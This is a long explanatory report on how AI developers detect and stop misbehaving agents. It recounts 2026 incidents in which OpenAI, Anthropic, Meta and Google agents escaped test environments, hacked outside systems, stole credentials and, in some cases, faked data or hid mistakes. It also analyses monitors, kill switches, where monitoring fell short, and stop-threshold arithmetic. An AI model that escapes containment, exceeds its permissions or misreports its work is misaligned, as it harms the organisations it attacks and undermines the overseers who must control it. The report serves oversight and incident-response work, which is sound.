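Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report of 29 September, describes a warning that did reach senior executives. Months before the incident, two employees emailed them to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

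The Times saw the emails, so this is stronger evidence than recollection alone. The employees appear to have identified a real weakness, since OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring software had not been running on the tests that led to the attack. It is unclear from the published details whether the emails were about those tests.

If the report is right, a better route for passing on concerns would not have been enough, because the warning reached executives who had the authority to act on it but were also responsible for the release schedule. A rule that tests could not start without monitoring would not have left the decision to them. Hindsight may distort this judgment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other warnings its executives received that year or how many proved unfounded.

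OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. He also said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve faster. Employees quoted in the summary said president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many everyday security decisions, while chief executive Sam Altman was not deeply involved.

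WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in early October. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but the dispute could make colleagues more reluctant to raise an alarm, just as fear of criticism makes some nurses reluctant to do so.

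### What other developers found

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review the records of its own hacking evaluations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had disclosed three incidents by the end of the month. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one Claude model entered an outside organisation's production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

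*Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that Anthropic distinguished these events from OpenAI's. Anthropic described them as a failure of containment, in which Claude could reach the open internet during tests that should have been sealed, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. The distinction matters for prevention but is little reassurance about detection, because an agent that already has internet access may not trigger the alarm that a breakout might.

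Anthropic found the incidents by searching old records, so there is no response time to compare with OpenAI's 5 hours and 34 minutes. The agents had finished before anyone could have recognised an emergency or ordered a stop. The search took about a week. In September the company reported a fourth case of a model entering outside systems without authorisation (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

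Meta and Google have made similar disclosures. According to the Chinese summary of the Times report, their most advanced systems, like Anthropic's, left test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. The summary gives no detection or response times for either company. It also reports that OpenAI has had the most incidents classed as concerning, with more than ten, including uninstructed attempts to break into organisations, hidden mistakes, invented data and unauthorised uploads. Such counts are hard to compare because a developer that searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents.

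METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. To explain a delay like the one between May and July, they would also need to interview the people who saw the warnings.

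## What AI developers have written down and rehearsed

OpenAI had a written plan for AI emergencies before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The company has changed its rules repeatedly since then, and a second escape in September tested some of them.

### The plan OpenAI had in July

OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan dates from May 2026. The company summarises the plan in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with Californian and EU rules. Under the plan, OpenAI may first learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether the event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to tell. Response teams investigate it and, if necessary, contain it.

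OpenAI's summary of the plan gives no time limit for any of this and does not list the signs that should lead staff to stop a model. The framework has three tiers for loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But the tiers rate a model's capabilities. A model is in the top tier if, among other things, monitoring its behaviour and written reasoning cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. The tiers may help executives decide whether to release a model, but they are little use to an engineer who sees an agent scanning the network.

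After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would add a protocol for misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers did not intend) to the plan. It explained that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. On 27 June, for example, the on-call staff had to judge a security alarm that a safety test had set off.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

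OpenAI announced a much more specific rule on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). They pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any readable reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity.

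If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The responders may also end the experiment themselves.

The rule combines trigger criteria, pre-delegated authority and a default-to-safe rule. If everyone meets the targets, the longest delay between the system picking up the activity and a pause is

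30 minutes to alert + 30 minutes to decide = 60 minutes.

There is no limit on how long an agent can misbehave before the system detects it. In August, the pause still depended on people acting as OpenAI expected.

The monitoring covers tests and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It applies when the model has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. For Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking ability, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

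### Applying the rule to the July alarm

OpenAI's security tool raised its alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Under the August rule, responders would have had to pause the tests by

12:03 + 0:30 = 12:33.

They began stopping the tests at 17:37, 5 hours and 4 minutes after that deadline. In between, the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets and, at 15:59, took full control of an underlying machine. A pause at 12:33 would probably have prevented both, but it would have come too late to help Hugging Face.

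This assumes that staff would have ranked the alarm as top priority. It came from a conventional security tool that had detected unusual account activity, whereas the 30-minute rule is part of the newer system for monitoring models. A lower rank would have carried no deadline.

The alarm of 27 June is a harder case. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test. The alarm was genuine in that the suspicious scanning had happened, but responders might still have called it false because the test seemed to be an innocent explanation. For the rule to work, OpenAI would have to define a false alarm as one in which the agent stayed within its limits, which responders cannot establish just by identifying the agent's test.

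The rule would not have applied to the late-May warning, which came from a team that saw agents on the internet. There is no record of an automatic alert, so the 30-minute period would not have begun. If the same deadline had applied to staff reports, and someone had reported the activity at 20:00 on 26 May (an invented time), the pause would have been due at 20:30, more than six weeks before the agents first took data from Hugging Face.

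### Triggers and decision rights

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August includes a plan that would deal better with a warning like the one in May. The company said it was developing severity levels, each with its own response, based on both employees' observations and automated alerts. The triggers would include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and defeating another company's security controls. The team in May had seen evidence of at least the first two.

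OpenAI also promised to settle who has the authority to make the main decisions in such an incident, including pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving restoration. Approving restoration matters because OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI said it would specify which teams must join a response. The Incident Command System (ICS) requires more than a list of teams, which can leave several groups involved and nobody in charge.

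### The second escape

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent reached the internet again. The agent, a model in training, had the ordinary task of working out who had written a blog post. When OpenAI's search tool did not produce the answer, the agent looked for other routes and eventually found one to services outside the company.

According to OpenAI, its monitoring raised a top-level alert about 12 minutes after the agent first received an outside reply. A person was checking the alert 3 minutes later. OpenAI had a mechanism to end a run automatically in this situation, but it failed, and the team became confused about whether the run had stopped. Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

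By the 30-minute rule, the pause was due 12 + 30 = 42 minutes after the first outside reply. If the two and a half hours also began with that reply, the shutdown was about

150 − 42 = 108 minutes late.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) counts the two and a half hours from the alert instead, which would put the shutdown even later.

Detection took 12 minutes, far better than in July, when agents spent more than eleven days on the internet before an alarm. This time most of the delay came in carrying out the stop. But OpenAI later found earlier attempts to reach outside services by the same kind of route, and its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them. A separate system that watched for this kind of traffic did not cover the training environment.

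The failure is also evidence about written rules in general, since it happened when the new rule was about a month old, even though the alert worked and someone responded almost at once. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI had to improve its security again because the upgrades it made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

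### Vetoes and a written dissent

Eight days after the escape, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI wants one before it starts or continues any reinforcement learning run with its most advanced models. The company describes the full safety case as an aspiration. It accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

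*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes OpenAI's safety review for training runs. After the training team writes its safety case, a different team member looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

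The veto resembles the go-around rule, under which either pilot can stop a landing. It would have been useful before the hacking tests restarted on 7 July. It is less useful in an emergency, because a training run can go wrong weeks after the review. Whoever writes the dissent may also report to the same managers as the people whose argument they are criticising.

For emergencies, the guidelines require staff to acknowledge priority alerts within a set time. If nobody does, the training run pauses automatically. This closes an important gap in the August rule, which allowed a run to continue because responders were asleep. But staff may acknowledge an alert immediately and then take hours to decide what to do about it. On 20 September a person was looking at the alert within 3 minutes, so an automatic pause for unanswered alerts would not have stopped the agent.

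OpenAI also wants a plan for immediately pausing every affected run when someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole. After a serious incident, investigators would look for the cause in the model's training, and OpenAI would publish the findings. Employees could apply to see the original records. When OpenAI announced the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them.

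At OpenAI, the senior leader in charge of a training run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company says it will count this in performance reviews. This makes the duty clear, but the same person presumably wants the run to succeed. The role also comes with the leader's everyday position, whereas fire services try to choose a commander by training.

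### A stop within 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI described a central system for stopping models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It connects to every research job that runs a model, so staff should no longer miss a little-used version, as they did for six days in July. If the system itself fails, model output stops, on the same principle as a reactor's control rods.

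OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards, on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. On paper, this removes the human decision for one important trigger, but the same kind of automatic stop failed in September.

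The 35 seconds cover only the last of the five steps from first sign to safe state. On 19 July responders took more than five hours to begin the stop, and a faster switch would have saved little of that time unless they had decided sooner. On 20 September, when staff apparently thought the run might already have stopped, a faster switch could have saved most of two hours.

Stopping a model's output may not restore a safe state either, because any accounts and files like those the agents left behind in July would remain. Responders would still need to find them and revoke any stolen access.

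OpenAI uses a gentler stop for some work on behalf of users. According to OpenAI, a monitor follows the agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session if the agent seems to be ignoring a limit. The user then examines what happened and can let the agent continue. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, but the person judging the alarm is also the one waiting for the work.

| Feature | What OpenAI has published | Main weakness |
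|---|---|---|
| Pre-assigned roles | A senior leader is responsible for each run and for the response to incidents in it | The leader has an interest in continuing |
| Pre-delegated authority | Responders who are paged may end the experiment | OpenAI was still settling other decision rights in August |
| Trigger criteria | A likely breach of a critical security boundary | Other severity levels were still in development in August |
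| Default-to-safe rule | A pause after 30 minutes of doubt, or if nobody answers | The automatic stop failed on 20 September |
| Drills | Automatic probes that test whether controls work | These test the machines more than the people |

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers' safety policies deal mainly with slower decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of policies from companies including Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, lists conditions for halting deployment and development among the elements they share. The usual condition is that a model develops a dangerous ability before the company has safeguards against it. Testing for such an ability can take weeks, which gives executives time to meet.

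In the 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to prepare procedures and run exercises for three kinds of incident: a model reaching a capability level that required a pause in training, a security breach involving model weights, and a serious weakness in a released model's safeguards. A named executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversaw the policy.

In February, Anthropic softened its earlier agreement to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own less than a month earlier. Good guardrails may make emergencies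 rarer, but engineers still need instructions for what to do when the guardrails fail.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, uses alert thresholds that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. This gives people time to act, much as nuclear plant operators declare an Alert before the public is at risk. When a model reaches a threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which internal councils review. The councils are better suited to deciding whether to release a model than to stopping an agent that is already inside another company's network.

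Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 commits the company to stopping development of a model and restricting access to a small group of experts if the model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes it lists and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough. Like Google's thresholds, this rule depends on what the model could help someone do.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 comes closest of the four to an emergency rule. The company said it would temporarily shut a system down completely if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably increase the chance of a catastrophe. It also planned to assign named owners to particular risks. The shutdown is a default of sorts, since it comes first and a more targeted response comes later. But someone must first judge that a catastrophe has become more likely, and words such as "unjustifiably" leave plenty to argue about at night.

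### Stops that OpenAI has made

OpenAI has halted some of its work several times since July, which is better evidence of its willingness to stop than any policy. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one.

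On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the critical level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems.

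Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development at the critical level. It acted on preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level, so the written trigger appears to have influenced a costly decision. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although it had shown how urgent they were.

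After the September escape, OpenAI stopped all use of tools by its most capable models, including in training and testing. It said it would resume only after confirming that the hole was closed and staging further attacks on its own defences. This was a more cautious way of resuming work than it had used in early July.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. Shelving a release protects the public from a model's faults but does not necessarily stop employees from using the model internally.

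OpenAI lost time and money to these pauses, so they are hard to dismiss as public relations. But in most cases, leaders who had already accepted that there was a problem made the decision deliberately, over days. The pauses give little indication of whether an engineer on a night shift would halt an expensive run on uncertain evidence.

### What US agencies now recommend

Companies now have some of the emergency thresholds that Somani and colleagues at RAND found missing in July 2025. One threshold, at OpenAI, is the breach of a critical security boundary. Another is a model reaching the internet from a sealed environment. Companies still have no common scale for telling a regulator or another developer how bad an incident is.

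In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which defines a control incident and a near-miss. The guidance has ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They apply mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

Several of the recommended practices closely match the five features. Developers should write a control policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, and build systems that enforce it automatically. They should have ways to block, contain or stop an agent's activity quickly, set clear indicators and severity scores, and run drills that cover every step from detection to reporting. Before restarting an agent, they should verify and strengthen its containment.

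The agencies also tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. If escapes are likely, a company should be more suspicious of an odd connection from a test environment than of one from an ordinary office network.

The agencies recommend that developers test their controls with simulated attacks by both people and AI systems before relying on them. They would allow AI systems to carry out these attacks only where straying outside the test could not harm critical systems, because an agent told to test the controls might get past them. They also want developers to validate their monitoring tools. Such a check might have revealed that OpenAI's traffic monitor did not cover the environment from which the agent escaped in September.

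Another recommended practice is for companies to set up a channel for reports from outsiders. With an established contact, OpenAI and Hugging Face might have connected their investigations sooner.

The agencies ask for rapid shutdown but set no time limit. A developer can therefore choose a limit that suits its systems, but an inspector has no equivalent of the 15-minute standard at nuclear plants for judging a five-hour delay too long.

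Some politicians want the power to order a stop themselves. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, linked the September escape to a push by US lawmakers for AI "kill switches". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that California's governor and members of Congress put forward three proposals involving emergency powers in November, none of which had become law. It argues that such powers need defined triggers, a person with authority to act and a tested shutdown procedure. Officials could order a stop only after hearing about the emergency, so their order could back up the company's own stop but could hardly replace it.

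### Reporting deadlines

Laws now in force or about to take effect mostly require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but largely lets them decide what the response should be.

| Rules | First report due |
|---|---|
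| California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm |

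The EU code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, whether or not they have signed the code.

Each set of rules defines a reportable incident differently. California's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that escapes from a test and steals data may or may not qualify.

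If all three sets of rules applied, a developer that discovered a cybersecurity breach on 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack, would have to report it by 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. The developer could meet every deadline and still leave its agents running for another day. It could also comply after failing to notice an attack for a month, because the deadlines are counted from when the company learns of the incident.

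Reports can still prevent later incidents. OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and a regulator that receives reports from every developer might see a pattern that no single company could. But a report doesn't stop the agents in the current emergency, which keep going until someone at the company stops them.

### What the exercises rehearse

RAND has run tabletop exercises on AI emergencies in Europe, and Axios reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had held their own. What an exercise can test depends largely on who takes part. Government officials can practise sharing information, warning the public and identifying their legal powers. They do not operate a developer's computers, so in their exercises they ask a company to stop the AI. They mostly rehearse the aftermath, or the long period in which the company has tried and failed to regain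 control.

Developers could rehearse stopping their systems, because they control them. Pausing a training run is the clearest example among the three scenarios Anthropic promised to prepare for. The other two, stolen weights and a weakness in a released model, begin after something has gone wrong, though restricting access to a model is also a kind of stop.

A tabletop discussion can reveal that two executives each think the other has the authority to halt a run, or that nobody knows whom to call at the weekend. It would probably not have revealed the faults of 20 September, when the automatic shutdown did not work and people were unsure whether the agent was still active. In a discussion, someone can say "we stop the run" and the group moves on without testing whether the run stops.

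OpenAI's planned probes and tripwires would test more of the technical system. The probes would regularly check whether controls are working, and the tripwires are decoys that should raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Neither would test how a tired engineer responds to a page. To test that, OpenAI could plant a realistic alert on a randomly chosen night, let the responders stop a real but unimportant run, and measure how long it takes until every copy of the agent has halted. Control Room would limit the disruption from such a drill, since staff can pause the run and restart it afterwards.

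## Arguments over whether the comparison holds

A drill can test how quickly a developer's staff stop an agent, but not whether rules from nuclear power, aviation and medicine suit AI work. Sociologists have argued since the 1980s over the related question of whether any organisation can reliably control a technology that is both complicated and fast.

### Central or local control

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory, which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems however hard people try to prevent them. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes two properties that make a system vulnerable. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, the parts depend on each other so closely that a failure spreads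 before anyone can step in.

A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled too, but it is simple enough that engineers can understand why it is failing, even if they cannot save it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

The two properties call for opposite kinds of command. People at the top should decide when events move fast and only they can see the whole system. But when small faults combine in strange ways, the operators closest to the equipment should decide, because only they can make sense of the faults. Perrow considers it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" to organise a system both ways at once, and sees no clear solution short of an expensive redesign. He would abandon some of the most dangerous systems or scale them back sharply.

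The tests that led to the Hugging Face attack look complex and tightly coupled, because the agents combined tools in ways OpenAI had not planned for and were working together within hours.

Another group of researchers replied to Perrow with high-reliability theory. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, where people do dangerous work with few disasters. They credited this record to training, learning from near-misses, backups and a shared commitment to safety. They also reported that these organisations combined central command with local authority to make decisions. On a carrier, for example, sailors work under the Navy's chain of command, but even the lowest-ranked can abort a landing.

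Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the sailor can only abort a landing. The arrangement works because both the action and the conditions for taking it are simple. Dulac and colleagues also doubt that carriers count as evidence against Perrow at all. The researchers who studied carriers did so in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft in bad weather. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Both systems are loosely coupled, and the people who run them understand the technology almost completely. AI developers do not understand their own technology that well.

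But Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic. Engineers can often remove a hazard or simplify a design, and they can put lifeboats on a ship without predicting every way it might sink. An emergency stop is like a lifeboat because it can work against failures nobody predicted.

The carrier's rule, like the go-around rule, makes stopping a local decision. For an AI developer, Perrow's dilemma arises again in the hours after someone halts an agent. One team could wipe a compromised machine while another is still copying its logs to find out which passwords the agent stole. Each team's decision is reasonable locally, but the wipe destroys evidence the other team needs.

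### How incident command combines the two

Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied how a fire department's Incident Command System (ICS) stays flexible despite being bureaucratic, and gave a three-part explanation. First, commanders can add posts, close them, or start again with a new arrangement when a plan fails. They can also let the person who knows most about a problem decide how to handle it, while keeping formal command themselves. Second, crews may improvise as long as they keep to the shared objectives. Third, officers continually work to maintain a shared understanding of the fire, so that one crew's choice does not endanger another.

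This is a plausible answer to Perrow. The hierarchy settles who is responsible, while much of the decision-making shifts among the people within it. But Bigley and Roberts drew their conclusions from one department with long experience of fires, and did not compare it with departments organised differently.

Other disaster researchers consider ICS too rigid for large disasters, in which nobody can really be in charge of dozens of independent organisations. *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) concluded that the US government's attempt to make ICS the basis of all disaster management "probably will not succeed as intended". The paper drew on nine disasters that federal search-and-rescue teams attended, and did find that the system suited a range of emergency tasks.

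*Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises* (Ansell and Keller, 2014) includes the argument that agencies are more likely to form a unified command when responders have trained in the Incident Command System and the emergency has a clear boundary. A developer that halts AI agents on its own machines can meet both conditions. Once the agents are inside other companies' systems, the emergency no longer has a clear boundary, and those companies' staff may never have practised with the developer's staff.

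### Two organisations that borrowed it

Ansell and Keller studied how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used ICS in the 2009 flu pandemic, with two researchers working inside the agency that autumn. Some public health officials disliked the idea, and one asked, "Are we firemen now?"

The objection had some merit, because the CDC's main job in a crisis is to find out what is happening and advise others. Its staff had to judge how severe the virus was and who was most at risk, while under pressure to avoid both underreacting and overreacting. The agency eventually revised ICS substantially. Ansell and Keller judged the result a success, though they based this on a single case. They advise other organisations to ask first whether their main task in a crisis is to carry out operations or to produce knowledge, and how widely their experts are scattered.

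An AI developer has to both halt agents and investigate what happened. Halting agents is an operation, and a fire-service structure suits it. The investigation has to establish what the agents did, which copies survive and why the model behaved that way. That is closer to the CDC's work, and the people who understand the model, the network and the stolen credentials are probably on different teams.

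Google has adapted ICS for software outages, under the name Incident Management at Google. An engineer who finds a serious fault can declare an incident and take command until someone else explicitly accepts the role. Only the operations lead's team may change the system. A communications lead keeps everyone else informed, and a shared document records what the team knows and has tried. Staff practise by acting out past outages and deliberately causing failures.

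Google's engineers have published one team's criteria for declaring an incident. The team declares one if it needs a second team's help, if customers can see the outage, or if an hour of concentrated work has not solved the problem. The last criterion would suit an AI developer well, because staff who could not explain an agent's behaviour after an hour would have to bring in more people.

Google's experience is the closest precedent because it involves software engineers who are on call at night and a system spread over many machines. However, an outage costs the company money until it is fixed, so everyone wants to declare it early and end it fast. In a control incident, the computers may be running perfectly, and the company loses money by responding. Faulty software also does not try to get around a repair, as an AI system might. The precedent therefore supports borrowing the roles, handovers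 and shared records, but it is much weaker evidence that staff would interrupt valuable work on a suspicion.

### When a stop is worth its cost

How strong does the suspicion have to be? Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real and *C* the cost of a needless stop. Let *L* be the loss that a stop would avoid in a real emergency, after subtracting the cost of the stop itself. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Stopping is better when

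*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

Some invented figures show how far the threshold can move:

| What the developer would stop | Cost of a needless stop | Avoidable loss | Stop if the chance of a real emergency exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent in a test | $5,000 | $5 million | 0.1% |
| The whole test | $50,000 | $5 million | 1% |
| A large training run | $2 million | $5 million | 29% |
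| A large training run | $2 million | $200 million | 1% |

A developer can lower the threshold of evidence for stopping by making stops less disruptive, for example by saving copies of a training run more often or by pausing one agent instead of a thousand.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a $2 million pause would prevent $100 million of damage, of which $95 million would fall on other companies. A developer that counted only its own $5 million would wait until it was 29 percent sure. If it counted everyone's losses, it would stop at

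2 ÷ (2 + 100) ≈ 2 percent.

This is an argument for setting the threshold in advance, with outsiders involved, instead of leaving it to the manager whose budget pays for the pause.

### False alarms and unknown losses

The formula treats each alarm as a separate event, but people remember the previous ones. Imagine a million test runs, 200 of which involve an escape. A monitor catches 95 percent of the escapes and also flags 1 percent of the harmless runs:

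200 × 0.95 = 190 real alarms, and
999,800 × 0.01 ≈ 9,998 false ones.

The chance that an alarm is real is 190 ÷ 10,188, or about 1.9 percent. That is above the 1 percent threshold for halting a test, so the developer should stop at every alarm, even though about 98 in 100 will be false.

Few people would keep doing that. If staff eventually acted on only 30 percent of the alarms, roughly the rate at which ward staff in MERIT called for help, they would stop 57 escapes. A less sensitive monitor might catch 80 percent of escapes and flag 0.1 percent of harmless runs, producing 160 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If staff trusted it enough to act every time, they would stop 160 escapes, nearly three times as many.

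Fatigue does not affect an automatic stop, but the managers who pay for it may loosen its criteria or switch it off. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) warns that false positives damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while false negatives let harm build up unseen. A needless stop can therefore weaken the response to the next one.

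Uncertainty about *L* is harder to deal with. Suppose an escape has a 99 percent chance of costing $1 million and a 1 percent chance of costing $10 billion. The average loss is about $101 million, and a $2 million pause is worthwhile once the probability reaches about 2 percent. If the chance of the $10 billion loss is 0.1 percent instead, the average falls to about $11 million and the threshold rises to 15 percent. The decision therefore depends on whether that chance is 1 percent or 0.1 percent, which nobody can measure.

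Someone who fears human extinction could justify a stop at almost any probability of it, which would mean never running the system. Leaders should make that decision before the work begins. An engineer on duty at 3 a.m. needs a preset number or warning sign to act on.

The formula also leaves out time. Suppose an alarm has a 2 percent chance of being real, and an investigation would settle the matter in 30 minutes. Halting a $50,000 test immediately has an expected cost of 0.98 × $50,000 = $49,000. If a real escape would do $10,000 of damage a minute, waiting has an expected cost of

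0.02 × 30 × $10,000 = $6,000,

so it is better to investigate first. But if the agent could do the full $5 million of damage within the half-hour, waiting has an expected cost of $100,000 and an immediate stop is better. A single 30-minute deadline for every alarm is therefore too slow for some and needlessly strict for others. An agent that is copying model weights to an outside server calls for an immediate cut-off.

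### How similar the industries have to be

Many people reject the nuclear comparison outright. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, treaties and power plants, and collected the usual objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, software is much harder to detect than uranium, and there is no consensus on how dangerous AI is.

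Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts and warnings, and we can learn from finding out why a successful nuclear rule would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of making the comparison, but it gives no reason to expect any particular rule to work. The 43 works also don't show how widely experts support the comparison, because Hatz selected works that use it.

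Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that reactors are a better comparison for AI than weapons, since both reactors and AI are useful technologies whose accidents could cost more than any company can pay. This answers some of the objections, but the main difference from AI remains, because a reactor also obeys well-understood physics and stays in one place.

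Kierans and colleagues describe a wider disagreement about borrowing controls from dangerous industries. Some people think AI developers can adopt these controls with minor changes. Others have found that methods from aviation and medical devices reveal hazards in AI systems, but only work if monitoring continues after release. Kierans and colleagues favour a third approach, which matches each tool to the kind of harm it handles best. This approach suits the comparison here, because the objections to emergency command apply to some of its features much more than to others.

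### Is there a safe state?

A tripped reactor still needs cooling for days, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. AI developers are better off in one respect, because a paused training run produces no heat and can stay on disk for months. Usually nothing outside the company depends on a test or a training run.

Halting agents can cause harm when they are doing useful work. If a company uses agents to find and repair holes in its network, halting them may leave the network open to attackers. An attacker who knew about the default-to-safe rule might even set off the alarm on purpose. Designers of electronic locks face the same choice, because a lock that opens in a power cut lets people escape from a fire but also lets burglars in.

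Gruetzemacher favours disconnection as the default if the stopping mechanism is compromised. This seems right for tests and training. For an agent that people depend on, the developer would have to prepare a different safe state before deploying it, such as handing the job to a simpler program or restricting the agent to reading data. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, advise giving AI systems only the resources and permissions that a task needs. That would also make emergencies easier to handle, because responders would have less to replace and fewer permissions to revoke.

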